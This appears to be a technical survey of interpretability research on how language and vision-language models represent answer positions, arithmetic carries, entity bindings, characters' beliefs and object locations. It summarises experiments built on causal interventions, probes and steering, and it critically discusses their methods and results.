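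| Input | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A. gray | B. black | C. white | D. brown | D |
| Source | P. green | Q. red | R. blue | S. pink | Q |

If the swapped state holds the position, the base run receives "second" and should answer "B", although the box is not black. If the state holds the finished letter, the answer would be "Q", and if the state has no effect on the answer, it would stay "D". If the source had also used the letters A to D, position and letter would both predict "B", and the swap could not show which one the state holds.

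DAS found the position in all three models tested. After training on only about 100 examples, its IIA at the best layer was 91 per cent for Llama, 93 per cent for Gemma and 100 per cent for Qwen. Replacing the whole vector gave an IIA of 68 per cent for Llama and 77 per cent for Gemma, so in these models the vector also contains other information that affects the answer. In Qwen, replacing the whole vector gave 99 per cent, so the rotation added little.

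The letter is a less interesting target because a model must already represent its answer near the end of the computation. Copying the whole vector at the right layer therefore transfers the source's letter, as it did in 99 to 100 per cent of cases.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain neurons

At least for these tasks, MIB also settles what to swap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, stands for something a person would recognise, such as a city being in France. Unlike DAS, an SAE learns from many vectors without using a causal model.

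To make the two more comparable, MIB trains a mask that selects the SAE features that best match the variable. It trains the same kind of mask on plain neurons, the unrotated dimensions of the vector. The table gives the IIA of each method at its best layer.

| Variable and model | Whole vector | Plain neurons | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Llama | 68% | 73% | 65% | 91% |
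| Answer position, Gemma | 77% | 84% | 65% | 93% |
| Carry, Llama | 45% | 58% | 55% | 65% |
| Carry, Gemma | 35% | 43% | 44% | 35% |
| Continent, Llama | 62% | 80% | 72% | 83% |
| Country, Llama | 53% | 59% | 57% | 64% |
| Language, Llama | 57% | 64% | 57% | 70% |

DAS usually scores highest, which is consistent with these variables being spread over many neurons. SAE features are meant to improve on plain neurons, but they do no better here. Arad and colleagues give scores for both on twelve combinations of variable and model. Neurons score higher on nine, and SAE features score higher on the other three by one point each. SAE features therefore offer no advantage here to someone who already has a variable in mind, though they may still help find unexpected concepts, where there is no causal model to train on.

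The four methods have trouble isolating the carry. Even DAS reaches only 65 per cent for Llama, and for Gemma it does worse than a mask on neurons. Both models add two-digit numbers well enough to qualify for the benchmark, so Gemma may add correctly without using a single carry variable, or it may represent the carry in a form that none of the methods can isolate.

### Non-linear methods and local regions

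One team entered the causal variable track of the 2025 competition, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the rotated dimensions through a small neural network during training. The simpler one, which the organisers call orthogonal, uses only the hyperbolic tangent, a fixed nonlinear function. The extensions are meant to let the search handle a variable that no set of straight directions separates cleanly.

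The gains were large for facts about cities. In Llama, the simpler method raised IIA at the best layer from 83 to 89 per cent for the continent, from 64 to 79 for the country and from 70 to 79 for the language. The version with the extra network did almost the same, so most of its flexibility was unnecessary. On multiple choice, the improvement was a few points at most, partly because DAS left little room for improvement. For the carry in Llama, IIA stayed at 65 per cent with the simpler method, and the team did not submit the version with the extra network.

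Arad and colleagues report these as significant gains, but warn that a flexible enough map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. They ask for further checks before concluding that Llama stores countries in this way. The extra network operates only during training, which may limit this risk, but a score on the benchmark cannot show whether the variable was already in the model.

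*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) drops a different assumption, that a concept has the same direction everywhere. Its method divides the space of internal vectors into many regions, each with its own small set of directions, and describes each vector as a region's centre plus an offset within that region. Like an SAE, the method learns this description without a causal model. A mask then selects the parts of the description that match a variable.

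For the continent, the new method scored 85.7 per cent on Gemma and 81.6 on Llama, against 84.2 and 81.1 for DAS. These differences are too small to be meaningful, especially as Shafran and colleagues took the DAS scores from earlier work instead of rerunning DAS. DAS scored higher in the other six comparisons, by a wide margin for the answer position in Llama (91.7 to 70.5 per cent). The new method beat SAE features in all eight comparisons.

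The more telling experiment used only the centres of the regions, without the offsets. On Gemma, the scores for cities hardly changed, at 86 per cent for the continent, 64 for the language and 59 for the country, but the score for the answer position fell from 80 to 39 per cent. Vectors for cities on the same continent seem to fall in the same regions, so the region alone is enough to identify the continent. The position of an answer depends on finer differences between otherwise similar vectors.

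### Numbers in more recent studies

Work in 2026 has moved on to problems that are only partly about numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* concludes that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months, using ordinary base-10 addition. On that account, to find the month six months after August, the model would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, although stepping directly around a cycle of twelve would also work.

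A language model could decide whether 3 kilometres is more than 500 metres by converting both to a common scale, or by comparing the numbers and the units separately. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used DAS to test causal models of these two procedures. Swapping the variables that represent the number difference and the unit difference steered the answers more strongly than swapping those that represent the overall magnitudes.

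The separate comparisons can still lead to the right answer. Take 3 kilometres and 500 metres. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the numbers differ by −2.2 and the units by +3, since a kilometre is a thousand metres. The sum is +0.8, so 3 kilometres is longer. The procedure becomes unreliable if a model gives the two differences unequal weight. If the numbers counted one and a half times as much as the units, the sum would be about −0.3 and the answer would be wrong. Two causal models that agree on every correct answer can therefore predict different mistakes.

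The carry has remained hard to find. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in models that add four-digit numbers by writing out the calculation. The researchers built pairs of problems in which the carry into one column differs and the final answers differ only in that column's digit. In 4,123 + 2,134 = 6,257 and 4,128 + 2,139 = 6,267, for example, the answer's units digit is 7 both times, but only the second sum carries a 1 into the tens.

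When Boundless DAS was run on two versions of a model from different stages of its training, the swap produced exactly the predicted answer on new problems in 1.6 per cent of cases for one version and 12.5 per cent for the other. These figures are not comparable with MIB's 65 per cent, because every swap here had to change the answer, and only one particular number counted as correct.

The scores were just as low, at 3.1 and 9.4 per cent, on the problems that the researchers had used to choose the intervention. The search therefore never found a good alignment, so overfitting does not explain the low scores here, although it did for the random LLaMA network. A model that writes out its working may not need to store the carry in one place, because it could recompute the carry from the previous column's digits, which are still in the text. Swapping one vector would then change little, even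 in a model that always carries correctly.

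## How do language models keep track of who has what?

Suppose a prompt reads "The apple is in box C and the pear is in box A. Which box is the pear in?" To answer, a language model has to represent which fruit is in which box. Researchers call this the binding problem. A list of the fruits and boxes isn't enough, because swapping the two boxes in the prompt would change the answer but not the list. The pairing exists only in the prompt, so the model can't recall it from training the way it might recall the capital of France.

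### Three ways to find the right box

A model could find the right box by position. The pear is the second fruit, so the model would pick the second box. It could also look up "pear" by name and retrieve the box stored with it. Or it could follow a direct pointer to the answer's own token. All three methods give the right answer on ordinary prompts, so Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of inputs on which the methods give different answers. Here is one of their pairs, with fruit in place of the original objects.

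| Input | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | apple, C | pear, A | plum, Q | fig, N | Which box is the fig in? | N |
| Source | apple, Q | plum, A | pear, C | fig, N | Which box is the pear in? | C |

The swap replaces the residual stream of the prompt's last token, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

| What the swapped state holds | Value in the source | Predicted answer |
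|---|---|---|
| Position in the list | third | Q, the third box in the base |
| Name of the fruit | pear | A, the pear's box in the base |
| Pointer to the answer | the token "C" | C |
| Nothing the model uses | none | N |

C is also the source's answer, so a state that held the finished answer would give C too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran a second test, with sources whose answer appears nowhere in the base. If the source put the pear in box Z, a pointer to Z would have nothing to refer to in the base, but a finished answer would still make the model output Z. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, swapping the state at the layer before retrieval did not produce the source's answer, but swapping it one layer later did. The earlier state therefore holds a pointer, not the answer.

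These models read from left to right, so a token can take in information only from earlier ones. In "the fig is in box N", the token for N can record "fig", so a search for "fig" can find N. But if the question is "What is in box N?", the answer comes before N, and the token for "fig" can't record which box follows. The researchers propose that N's token instead picks up a pointer to "fig", which then passes through the question to the last token.

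### Binding identifiers

In an earlier paper, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that language models label things that belong together. In one example, they told the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for one person's city. On their account, the model attaches one label, or binding ID, to both Alice and France, and another to both Bob and Thailand. It then answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's label.

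If the model links names to countries through such labels, replacing the states at "France" with those of the first country in another prompt should change Alice's country but not Bob's, and this is what happened. The labels should also keep working if the tokens change places. LLaMA adds information about position inside each attention layer, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without changing its content. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names barely affected the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of the question.

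Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the label is simply a vector added to the rest of the state. For attribute a in pair k, the state would be

state(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) the label. Subtracting the average state of first countries from that of second countries, over 500 samples, cancels out the countries and leaves b(1) − b(0). The researchers added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the labels. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original pairing.

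| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

When both sets of labels were exchanged (last row), each person again matched the original country and accuracy recovered, so the intervention doesn't just damage the model. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

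The labels also transferred between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, the researchers replaced the labels in the capitals task with labels estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 71 per cent with labels from a task about coloured shapes and 80 per cent with labels from one about food. It was 88 per cent with the task's own labels and about 30 per cent with no labels. In a multiple-choice task, however, another model appeared to store each option and its letter together, without a shared label.

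These labels reflect order, since the researchers estimated them by comparing first pairs with second pairs. The position test shows only that the tokens can move after they have been labeled. Later studies call such labels ordering IDs.

Exchanging labels worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models, but larger models may not be able to keep track of more pairs. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured how many pairs 30 models could track and found that the number stayed flat across the Pythia family. One word may also belong to two pairs, as when Alice prepares food and Bob eats it. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that open-source models struggled to store both relationships on one token, while frontier models could do so.

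### Looking back for a character's belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole computation from story to answer. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to state what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character could not know.

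They call the central operation a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to information that may be useful later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention then matches the two and brings the payload forward. In a transformer, the attention that token t pays to an earlier token s is proportional to

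exp( q(t) · k(s) / √d )

where q(t) is a query vector computed from the later token's state, k(s) is a key vector computed from the earlier one's, and d is their length. The pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key, so a match gives a large product.

For a question about Carla's cup, the proposed causal model has these steps:

1. Give each character, container and drink an ordering ID, "first" or "second" of its kind.
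2. Copy the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which also holds the drink's own ID.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, copy their IDs to the last token of the prompt.
4. Match these with the copies at "coffee" and bring back the drink's ID, "second". This is the binding lookback.
5. Use "second" as a new pointer, match it with the ID at "coffee", and bring back the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

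To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues used sources in which Carla comes first and the drinks are new. Suppose Carla fills the cup with tea in the source. After a swap at the last token, the model would answer "tea" if that token carried the finished answer. If it carried a search by name, the model would answer "coffee", because the question asks about Carla and her cup in both stories. If it carried an ordering ID of "first", the model would answer "beer", which is the first drink in the base and wrong for both prompts.

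Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, answered "beer" after the researchers swapped states in layers 34 to 52 and "tea" after they swapped states beyond layer 56. They also swapped states at earlier tokens. Each test used 80 pairs that the model answered correctly, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was high in the layers shown.

| State swapped | Layers with high IIA |
|---|---|
| IDs at the characters and containers | 20–34 |
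| IDs collected at the drinks | 33–38 |
| Drink's ID at the last token | 34–52 |
| Drink's name at the last token | after 56 |

Swapping the drink's name gave an IIA of 100 per cent. The result in the first row depends on holding the drink tokens fixed. Without that restriction, new IDs reach both the address and the pointer, so the two still match and the answer should stay the same. IIA was low in that version, as expected. This is a useful check because an intervention that merely disturbed the model would probably have changed the answer in both versions.

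Some stories add a visibility sentence, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model seems to need a third lookback to use this information. Swapping the states of the visibility sentence changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Swapping both worked from layer 10 onwards, including the layers where neither swap worked alone. This is the expected result if an address in the sentence has to match a pointer in the question. The researchers think the payload may be the ID of the observed character, but this is less certain.

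The larger Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. Of 15 models, these were the only ones to score above 80 per cent both with and without visibility sentences, so the account describes models that succeed at the task. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B seemed to go through the same stages in similar layers but stored the information in different subspaces.

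In the stories without visibility sentences, a character's belief depends only on who filled which container with what, so these stories mainly test binding. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared false beliefs, where a character looks away while something moves, with photographs taken before a move and Python variables that keep an old value. In Qwen2.5-14B, some attention heads responded to whether the belief, photograph or variable still matched the current state, and the heads that retrieved the answer were mostly later.

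Sahin and colleagues then added a direction estimated from the photograph prompts to the first group of heads while the model answered belief questions. This shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 logits (raw output scores), compared with 20.9 for a direction estimated from the belief prompts. When they added the belief direction while the model answered photograph questions, the effect was 68 per cent of that produced by the photograph direction. The model therefore uses much the same mechanism for beliefs as for out-of-date pictures, though some processing may also be specific to beliefs.

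### When position is not enough

In a story with two drinks, every drink is either first or last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups and found that position works best in those two places. In the middle of a list of 20, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers after a swap. Many of the answers that matched none of the three hypotheses were near the position taken from the source, as if the model encoded position only approximately.

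Names and pointers make up for this. The model relies mostly on the name when the answer comes last in its group, as the box does in "the fig is in box N", and more on the pointer when the answer comes first. The researchers found this pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on only two tasks.

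They then combined the three mechanisms in one causal model, which gives each item i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_name(l) × 1{i = l} + w_pointer(r) × 1{i = r}

Here p, l and r are the places in the list picked out by position, name and pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ depends on p, so the position term can be sharp at the ends of the list and blurred in the middle. The other two terms each favour a single item. The researchers fitted the weights to the results of swaps for 70 per cent of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and kept another 15 per cent for testing.

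The table shows how closely several causal models matched Gemma-2-2B's probabilities on a task about musicians. Scores are averaged over the answer's three possible positions in its group, and a score of 1 means identical probabilities.

| Causal model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Exact position only | 0.44 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Name and pointer, without position | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
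| Exact position, name and pointer | 0.85 |
| Blurred position, name and pointer | 0.95 |

The position-only model scores 0.44, and the combined model scores 0.95. Either change to the position-only model closes more than half of this gap. Blurring position raises the score to 0.76, and adding names and pointers while keeping position exact raises it to 0.85. The scores measure agreement with probabilities averaged over 150 swaps for each combination, so 0.95 describes how well the combined model matches the language model's typical behaviour, not its answer to every prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, the combined model scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on two tasks.

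Position became less reliable for items in the middle as the lists grew longer. Longer lists also contain more text, so the researchers padded the shorter ones to the length of a 20-item list with sentences such as "this is a known fact". Padding changed the results little, so the number of items matters more than the number of words.

The pattern held as filler made the text up to about ten times longer, but with more filler, the name mechanism weakened and information about position became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no information about position remained for the first half of the list, except for the first item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this might help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

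A causal model that includes only position can therefore score well on lists of two or three items and fail on lists of 20, even though the network is the same. Testing more short prompts wouldn't reveal the problem. Longer prompts wouldn't reveal it either if all three mechanisms point to the same item, because any of the three would then seem to explain the network's correct answer. The test requires both a long list and a source prompt that makes the mechanisms point to different items.

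### Newer models rely less on position

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the three-way test on 22 models and 29 tasks, with 20 items per list. Thirteen models use rotary position encoding in every layer, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. The other nine, including Gemma-3 and Gemma-4, vary the encoding between layers, and some leave it out of certain layers.

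Position was the most common mechanism in all thirteen models of the first kind, while either name or pointer was the most common in all nine models of the second kind. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, position accounted for 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B and 22 per cent in the smallest Gemma-4. The nine models in the 2025 study are all of the first kind, so its finding that models mix three mechanisms generalises better than its account of how often they use each one.

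These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. In one, some layers attended only to nearby tokens and the rest had no position encoding. This lowered the ratio of position to the other two mechanisms from 0.30 to 0.14. Restricting attention to nearby tokens while keeping the encoding in every layer did not lower the ratio. But even the standard small model used names for 57 per cent of its answers on the box task and position for only 18 per cent, so the encoding is not the only influence. Training data may also matter. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position, while those also trained on images matched items by content.

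The mix of mechanisms also seems to affect what a model does well. When a question had several answers, the small model without position encoding in its long-range layers found 81 per cent of the requested items, compared with 35 per cent for the standard model. But it scored only 57 per cent when it had to choose between keys that shared two of their four words, while the standard model scored 85 per cent.

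### When the contents change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied prompts that describe seven boxes and then put objects into them, remove objects or move them. CodeLlama-13B appears to collect the information it needs once it reaches the question, rather than updating a record of the boxes after each sentence. At the end of the prompt, probes identified with nearly 90 per cent accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the queried box, but located objects across all the boxes with less than 30 per cent accuracy.

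Putting an object into a box works much like the binding described above, but removal is cruder. The model marks the object as removed and makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just the one named. This still gives the right answer in the original dataset, where each object exists only once. Probes could read the mark at both the object's token and the box's number, but the model named the object again only when the mark was erased at the object's token.

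Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new errors. If the hat is in box 3 and the prompt contains "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should stay in box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat when listing the contents of box 3 in 84 per cent of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark at the best single layer made the models include the hat again in 66 and 59 per cent of these failures, respectively. Erasing the mark helped less when the prompt removed an object and later put it into another box, probably because the model must then also get the order of the two operations right.

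## How do vision-language models tell which object is where?

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell the two pictures apart, a vision-language model (VLM) has to bind each colour to the right shape, much as a language model has to bind each fruit to its box. Using location is a natural way to do this, because an object's colour and shape occupy the same place in the image.

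Most current VLMs join two networks, a vision encoder and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each one. A small component called a projector converts these vectors into the format of the language model's tokens. The language model then processes these image tokens together with the words of the question, which come after them. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma among the model families with this design. Because the language model reads from left to right, the words of the question can take in information from the image tokens, but not the other way round.

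Location can enter this process at two points. The encoder receives each patch's position in the image and may include it in the patch's vector. The language model could also work out the layout from each token's position in the sequence.

### A label for each place

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied Qwen2-VL-7B with a caption task. The image shows several coloured shapes, the caption describes all but one, and the model has to describe the remaining one. If the image contains a red square and a blue circle and the caption mentions only the red square, the model should continue with "blue circle".

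Assouel and colleagues first compared the model's states at the last token of the caption, using images with six objects. In layers 19 and 20, the states grouped by the missing object's location, whatever the object looked like. In layers 23 to 27, they grouped by its colour and shape. This suggests that the model first selects a place and then looks up what is there. The researchers call the label for a place a position ID.

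The researchers tested this causally by swapping the outputs of single attention heads at the last token. In one test, the source image contained the same two objects as the base image, with their positions reversed.

| Image | Left | Right | Described in the caption | Missing object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | red square | blue circle | red square | blue circle |
| Source | blue circle | red square | red square | blue circle |

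A head that carries the missing object's features has the same output for both images, so swapping it should change nothing. Swapping a head that carries the object's place brings in "left" from the source image. The red square is on the left in the base image, so the model should answer "red", repeating the object the caption has already described. Heads with this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21.

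In a second test, the source had a different object in the blue circle's place, so only heads that carry features should change the answer. Most of these heads were in layers 21 to 27. An earlier group of heads, in layers 15 to 17, matches each object described in the caption to its place in the image.

If the later heads use the place as an address, changing the addresses should send them to the wrong object. The researchers used images of four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of a named shape. They took the average difference between the attention keys (the vectors that queries are matched against) at two places, added it to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. In layers 21 to 28, this made the model give the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. It worked much less well in earlier layers or when applied to every layer at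 once.

The labels also have an order. When asked to list four objects in a regular grid, the model always named them row by row from the top, going left to right. Swapping the position IDs of the first object and another one always changed which object it named first.

Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in the expanded *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, found the same three groups of heads in seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. They also tested the models on computer-generated scenes of two animals in realistic surroundings, where changing the position IDs made the models name the other animal's colour more than 79 per cent of the time, for every model and every group of heads. These are the best results from a search over the strength of the change and the number of heads, so they don't show the intervention's typical effect.

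The expanded study also tested whether a position ID encodes an object's position in the image or its position relative to the other objects. The researchers put two-by-two groups of objects in different corners of a three-by-three grid, so that one object was always in the centre of the image. That object was at the bottom right of one group and the top left of another. In the Qwen models, the states at the last token mainly reflected the object's position within its group. This pattern was less clear in the LLaVA models.

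### Swapping squares and swapping strips

These experiments did not show whether the encoder or the language model creates the position ID at the last token. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) addressed this question with five models: the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B.

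In their simplest setting, an image contains three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name the colour of the square on a given side of the middle one. Other settings use coloured shapes, pictures of everyday objects, and photographs joined so that a central object has a neighbour on each side. For each setting and direction, the researchers used 100 pairs of images that the model answered correctly, but only 50 for Pixtral because it made so many mistakes. Their version of IIA is the average probability of the predicted answer, instead of the share of swaps that produce it.

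They began with the last token. Here is an example of a pair.

| Input | Left | Middle | Right | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | red | green | blue | Left of the green square? | red |
| Source | brown | grey | black | Right of the grey square? | black |

In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the state at any layer up to 19 left the answer at "red". From layer 20 to layer 22, the answer became "blue", the colour on the right of the base image, so the state carried the position "right" but no colour. From layer 23 on, the answer was "black", so the model had already retrieved the colour. The other four models went through the same three stages at different layers. This agrees closely with the earlier finding that the model selects a place around layer 19 and retrieves features afterwards.

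Cui and colleagues then tested the image tokens, using a source that mirrors the base, with blue on the left and red on the right. They copied the red square's tokens from the right of the source to the left of the base, and the blue square's tokens from the left of the source to the right of the base. The base still has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, but each square's tokens now come from an image in which it was on the opposite side. If the tokens carry the square's position in the source and the model uses it, the model's answer for the square "left of green" should now be blue.

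Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. Swapping whole vertical strips, each containing a square and the background above and below it, changed the answer to "blue". The strip swap worked on the encoder's output tokens, before the language model's first layer, and kept working up to about layer 24. The encoder must therefore supply position information that the language model uses, and much of it must be in the background tokens.

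Probe results supported the same conclusion. Cui and colleagues trained probes only on the objects' tokens to distinguish left, middle and right. When they applied these probes to the rest of the image, the probes also classified the background above and below the left square as "left", and likewise for the middle and right.

Qwen2-VL-7B represents each of these images as a 12-by-12 grid of tokens, and each square covers four. Swapping two squares replaces only 8 of the 144 tokens, while swapping two full-height strips, each four tokens wide, replaces 96. The experiment is good evidence that the squares' tokens are not enough, but it can't show whether the background would be enough by itself, because the strips include the squares.

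The encoder's design helps explain the strips. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at the start, so patches in the same column have something in common before any processing, and the strips are present from the first layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses position only inside its attention layers, and the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

### What the language model can rebuild

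To test what the language model can do without information from the encoder about the squares' order, Cui and colleagues removed that information from the image tokens. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of an image, and replaced the background tokens with those of an empty image. The new tokens took the same places in the sequence as the old ones. The table gives accuracy before and after the replacement. Guessing among the three objects would give 33 per cent.

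| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Accuracy fell sharply in the Qwen and Gemma models but mostly stayed above chance. The researchers then swapped the squares' tokens again, this time without the background. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping them in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer. The language model had evidently built its own record of the order and stored it at the objects' tokens, as language models do with text.

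They conclude that the encoder is the main source of order information and the language model is a backup. The drop in accuracy may overstate the difference, because the replacement may add misleading position information as well as removing the correct information. All three squares come from the middle of an image, so their tokens may encode a middle position for each one, which could cause some of the errors.

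A further test by Cui and colleagues supports that concern. They shifted the rows of squares left or right, so that a square's place in the row no longer determined its place in the image. Swapping the encoder's output then gave substantial probability to both the answer predicted by place in the image and the one predicted by place in the row. Swapping the language model's own record almost always gave the answer predicted by place in the row. Both results fit the earlier finding of relative position IDs in the Qwen models, since that study measured them at the last token, deep inside the language model.

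The encoder is not the main source in every model. In Pixtral, swapping strips changed the answer only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers in which the language model builds its own record. Pixtral seems to rely on this backup record alone, which may be why it answers so few of these simple questions correctly. In Gemma, swapping the encoder's output changed the answers for rows of squares but not for columns. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the encoder is still the main source, even though swapping the tokens before the language model's first layer had no effect. Its encoder also feeds information directly into the language model's early layers, and swaps worked from layer 1 onwards.

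### How local is a position?

Work on binding in text suggested that a language model attaches a label to each item as it processes the input. The first VLM study was consistent with this, as it found position IDs at the patches that cover each object. But the strip experiments showed that, in most of the models tested, the position information already exists before the language model starts processing and extends well beyond the objects.

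The two teams' results conflict on the second point. Assouel and colleagues changed only the keys of the objects' patches and redirected Qwen2-VL-7B almost every time. In the same model, Cui and colleagues swapped the objects' tokens and saw little effect.

Differences in method may account for this. The first team changed the keys in all the retrieval layers at once, so the model could not undo the change. The second team replaced the tokens' states at only one layer, so later layers could have restored a square's original position from the untouched background. The questions also differed, with one about a named shape and the other about the neighbour of a named square. Running both interventions on the same images and questions would help settle the matter.

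### Strengthening the signal in photographs

The swaps require pairs of images that differ in exactly one respect, which are easy to make with coloured squares but hard to make with ordinary photographs. For photographs, Cui and colleagues used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's states. They took pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and asked the model questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the two options, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

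The steering used the directions that the position probes had learned:

new image token = image token + α × probe direction

The researchers applied this to every image token and every probe direction, so they did not need to know where the objects were. The strength α ranged from 1 to 15. The table shows how many wrong answers became right, compared with random directions.

| How the strength was chosen | Gemma-3-4B | Random | Qwen2-VL-2B | Random |
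|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value for each question | 40% | 10% | 54% | 13% |
| One value for all questions | 27% | 8% | 43% | 13% |
| Chosen on other questions | 22–29% | 0–17% | 32–38% | 16–19% |

The 40 and 54 per cent figures are upper bounds, because picking the best strength for each question requires knowing the right answer. The last row is closest to what a user could achieve. It covers left–right and above–below questions separately, with only 21 to 41 failures in each group. The advantage over random directions is smaller in that row but still present.

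It is less clear why the method works. The formula as written makes the same addition to every token, so it doesn't change the differences between tokens and can't indicate which object is on the left. The researchers describe it as amplifying the order signal, but it might also push the model towards one of the two answers, which would correct mistakes when that answer is right and cause new ones when it is wrong.

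A test on all 440 questions, including those the models had answered correctly, measures both the mistakes that steering corrects and the right answers it spoils. At a strength of 6, steering corrected 37 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes and spoiled 6 per cent of its right answers, raising accuracy from 60 to 71 per cent. For Gemma, it corrected 23 per cent of the mistakes but spoiled 19 per cent of the right answers, so accuracy rose only from 52.7 to 53.6 per cent. Counting only the corrected mistakes would therefore greatly overstate the benefit for Gemma.

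The swaps on controlled images show which information a model uses when it answers correctly, whereas steering shows that changing a model's image tokens can improve its answers. Steering doesn't establish that a weak signal caused the original mistake or that the encoder is the usual source of the information the model uses. Pixtral's encoder, for example, contributed little on the coloured squares, yet steering its output with the best strength for each question corrected 54.5 per cent of the model's 44 mistakes on photographs, against 2.3 per cent for random directions.

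The two larger Qwen models got more than 95 per cent of the COCO questions right, so they made too few mistakes for a meaningful test. The steering results therefore apply mainly to small models that struggle with the task.

### From the image to the words

Kang and colleagues carried out swaps on photographs, using each photograph's mirror image as the source. Mirroring reverses left and right but keeps the objects and scene the same. They asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, then swapped the image tokens, all the text tokens, or only the words that name the objects.

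Swapping the image tokens in early layers changed the answer, but swapping them after the middle of the network had no effect. Swapping the text tokens had a growing effect in later layers. Swapping the object words alone changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that the model stores the locations of the dog and the newspaper in the tokens for "dog" and "newspaper", then compares the two locations at those tokens.

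To isolate the location, Kang and colleagues placed objects at each point (i, j) of a four-by-four grid and recorded the state at the object's word. They then subtracted the average for that object:

Δ(i, j) = state with the object at (i, j) − average state over all sixteen places

Averaging Δ over many objects removes its dependence on any particular object and leaves a vector for the place, called a spatial ID. The calculation resembles the one Feng and Steinhardt used to isolate binding labels in text.

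If spatial IDs determine the answer, adding the ID for the opposite side should reverse the answer. In 11 VLMs, this reversed a median of about 64 per cent of answers on COCO photographs, compared with 29.5 per cent for random vectors of the same length. The vectors were five times as long as the state they modified, which helps explain why even random ones reversed so many answers, but the gap between the two rates shows that the vector's direction matters.

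Kang and colleagues also suggest how spatial IDs arise. If a patch's vector is roughly the sum of a content part and a position part, attention from the word "dog" to the dog's patches copies both. Averaging over places and objects then removes the content and leaves a transformed version of the position. This is consistent with the finding that position information usually begins in the encoder.

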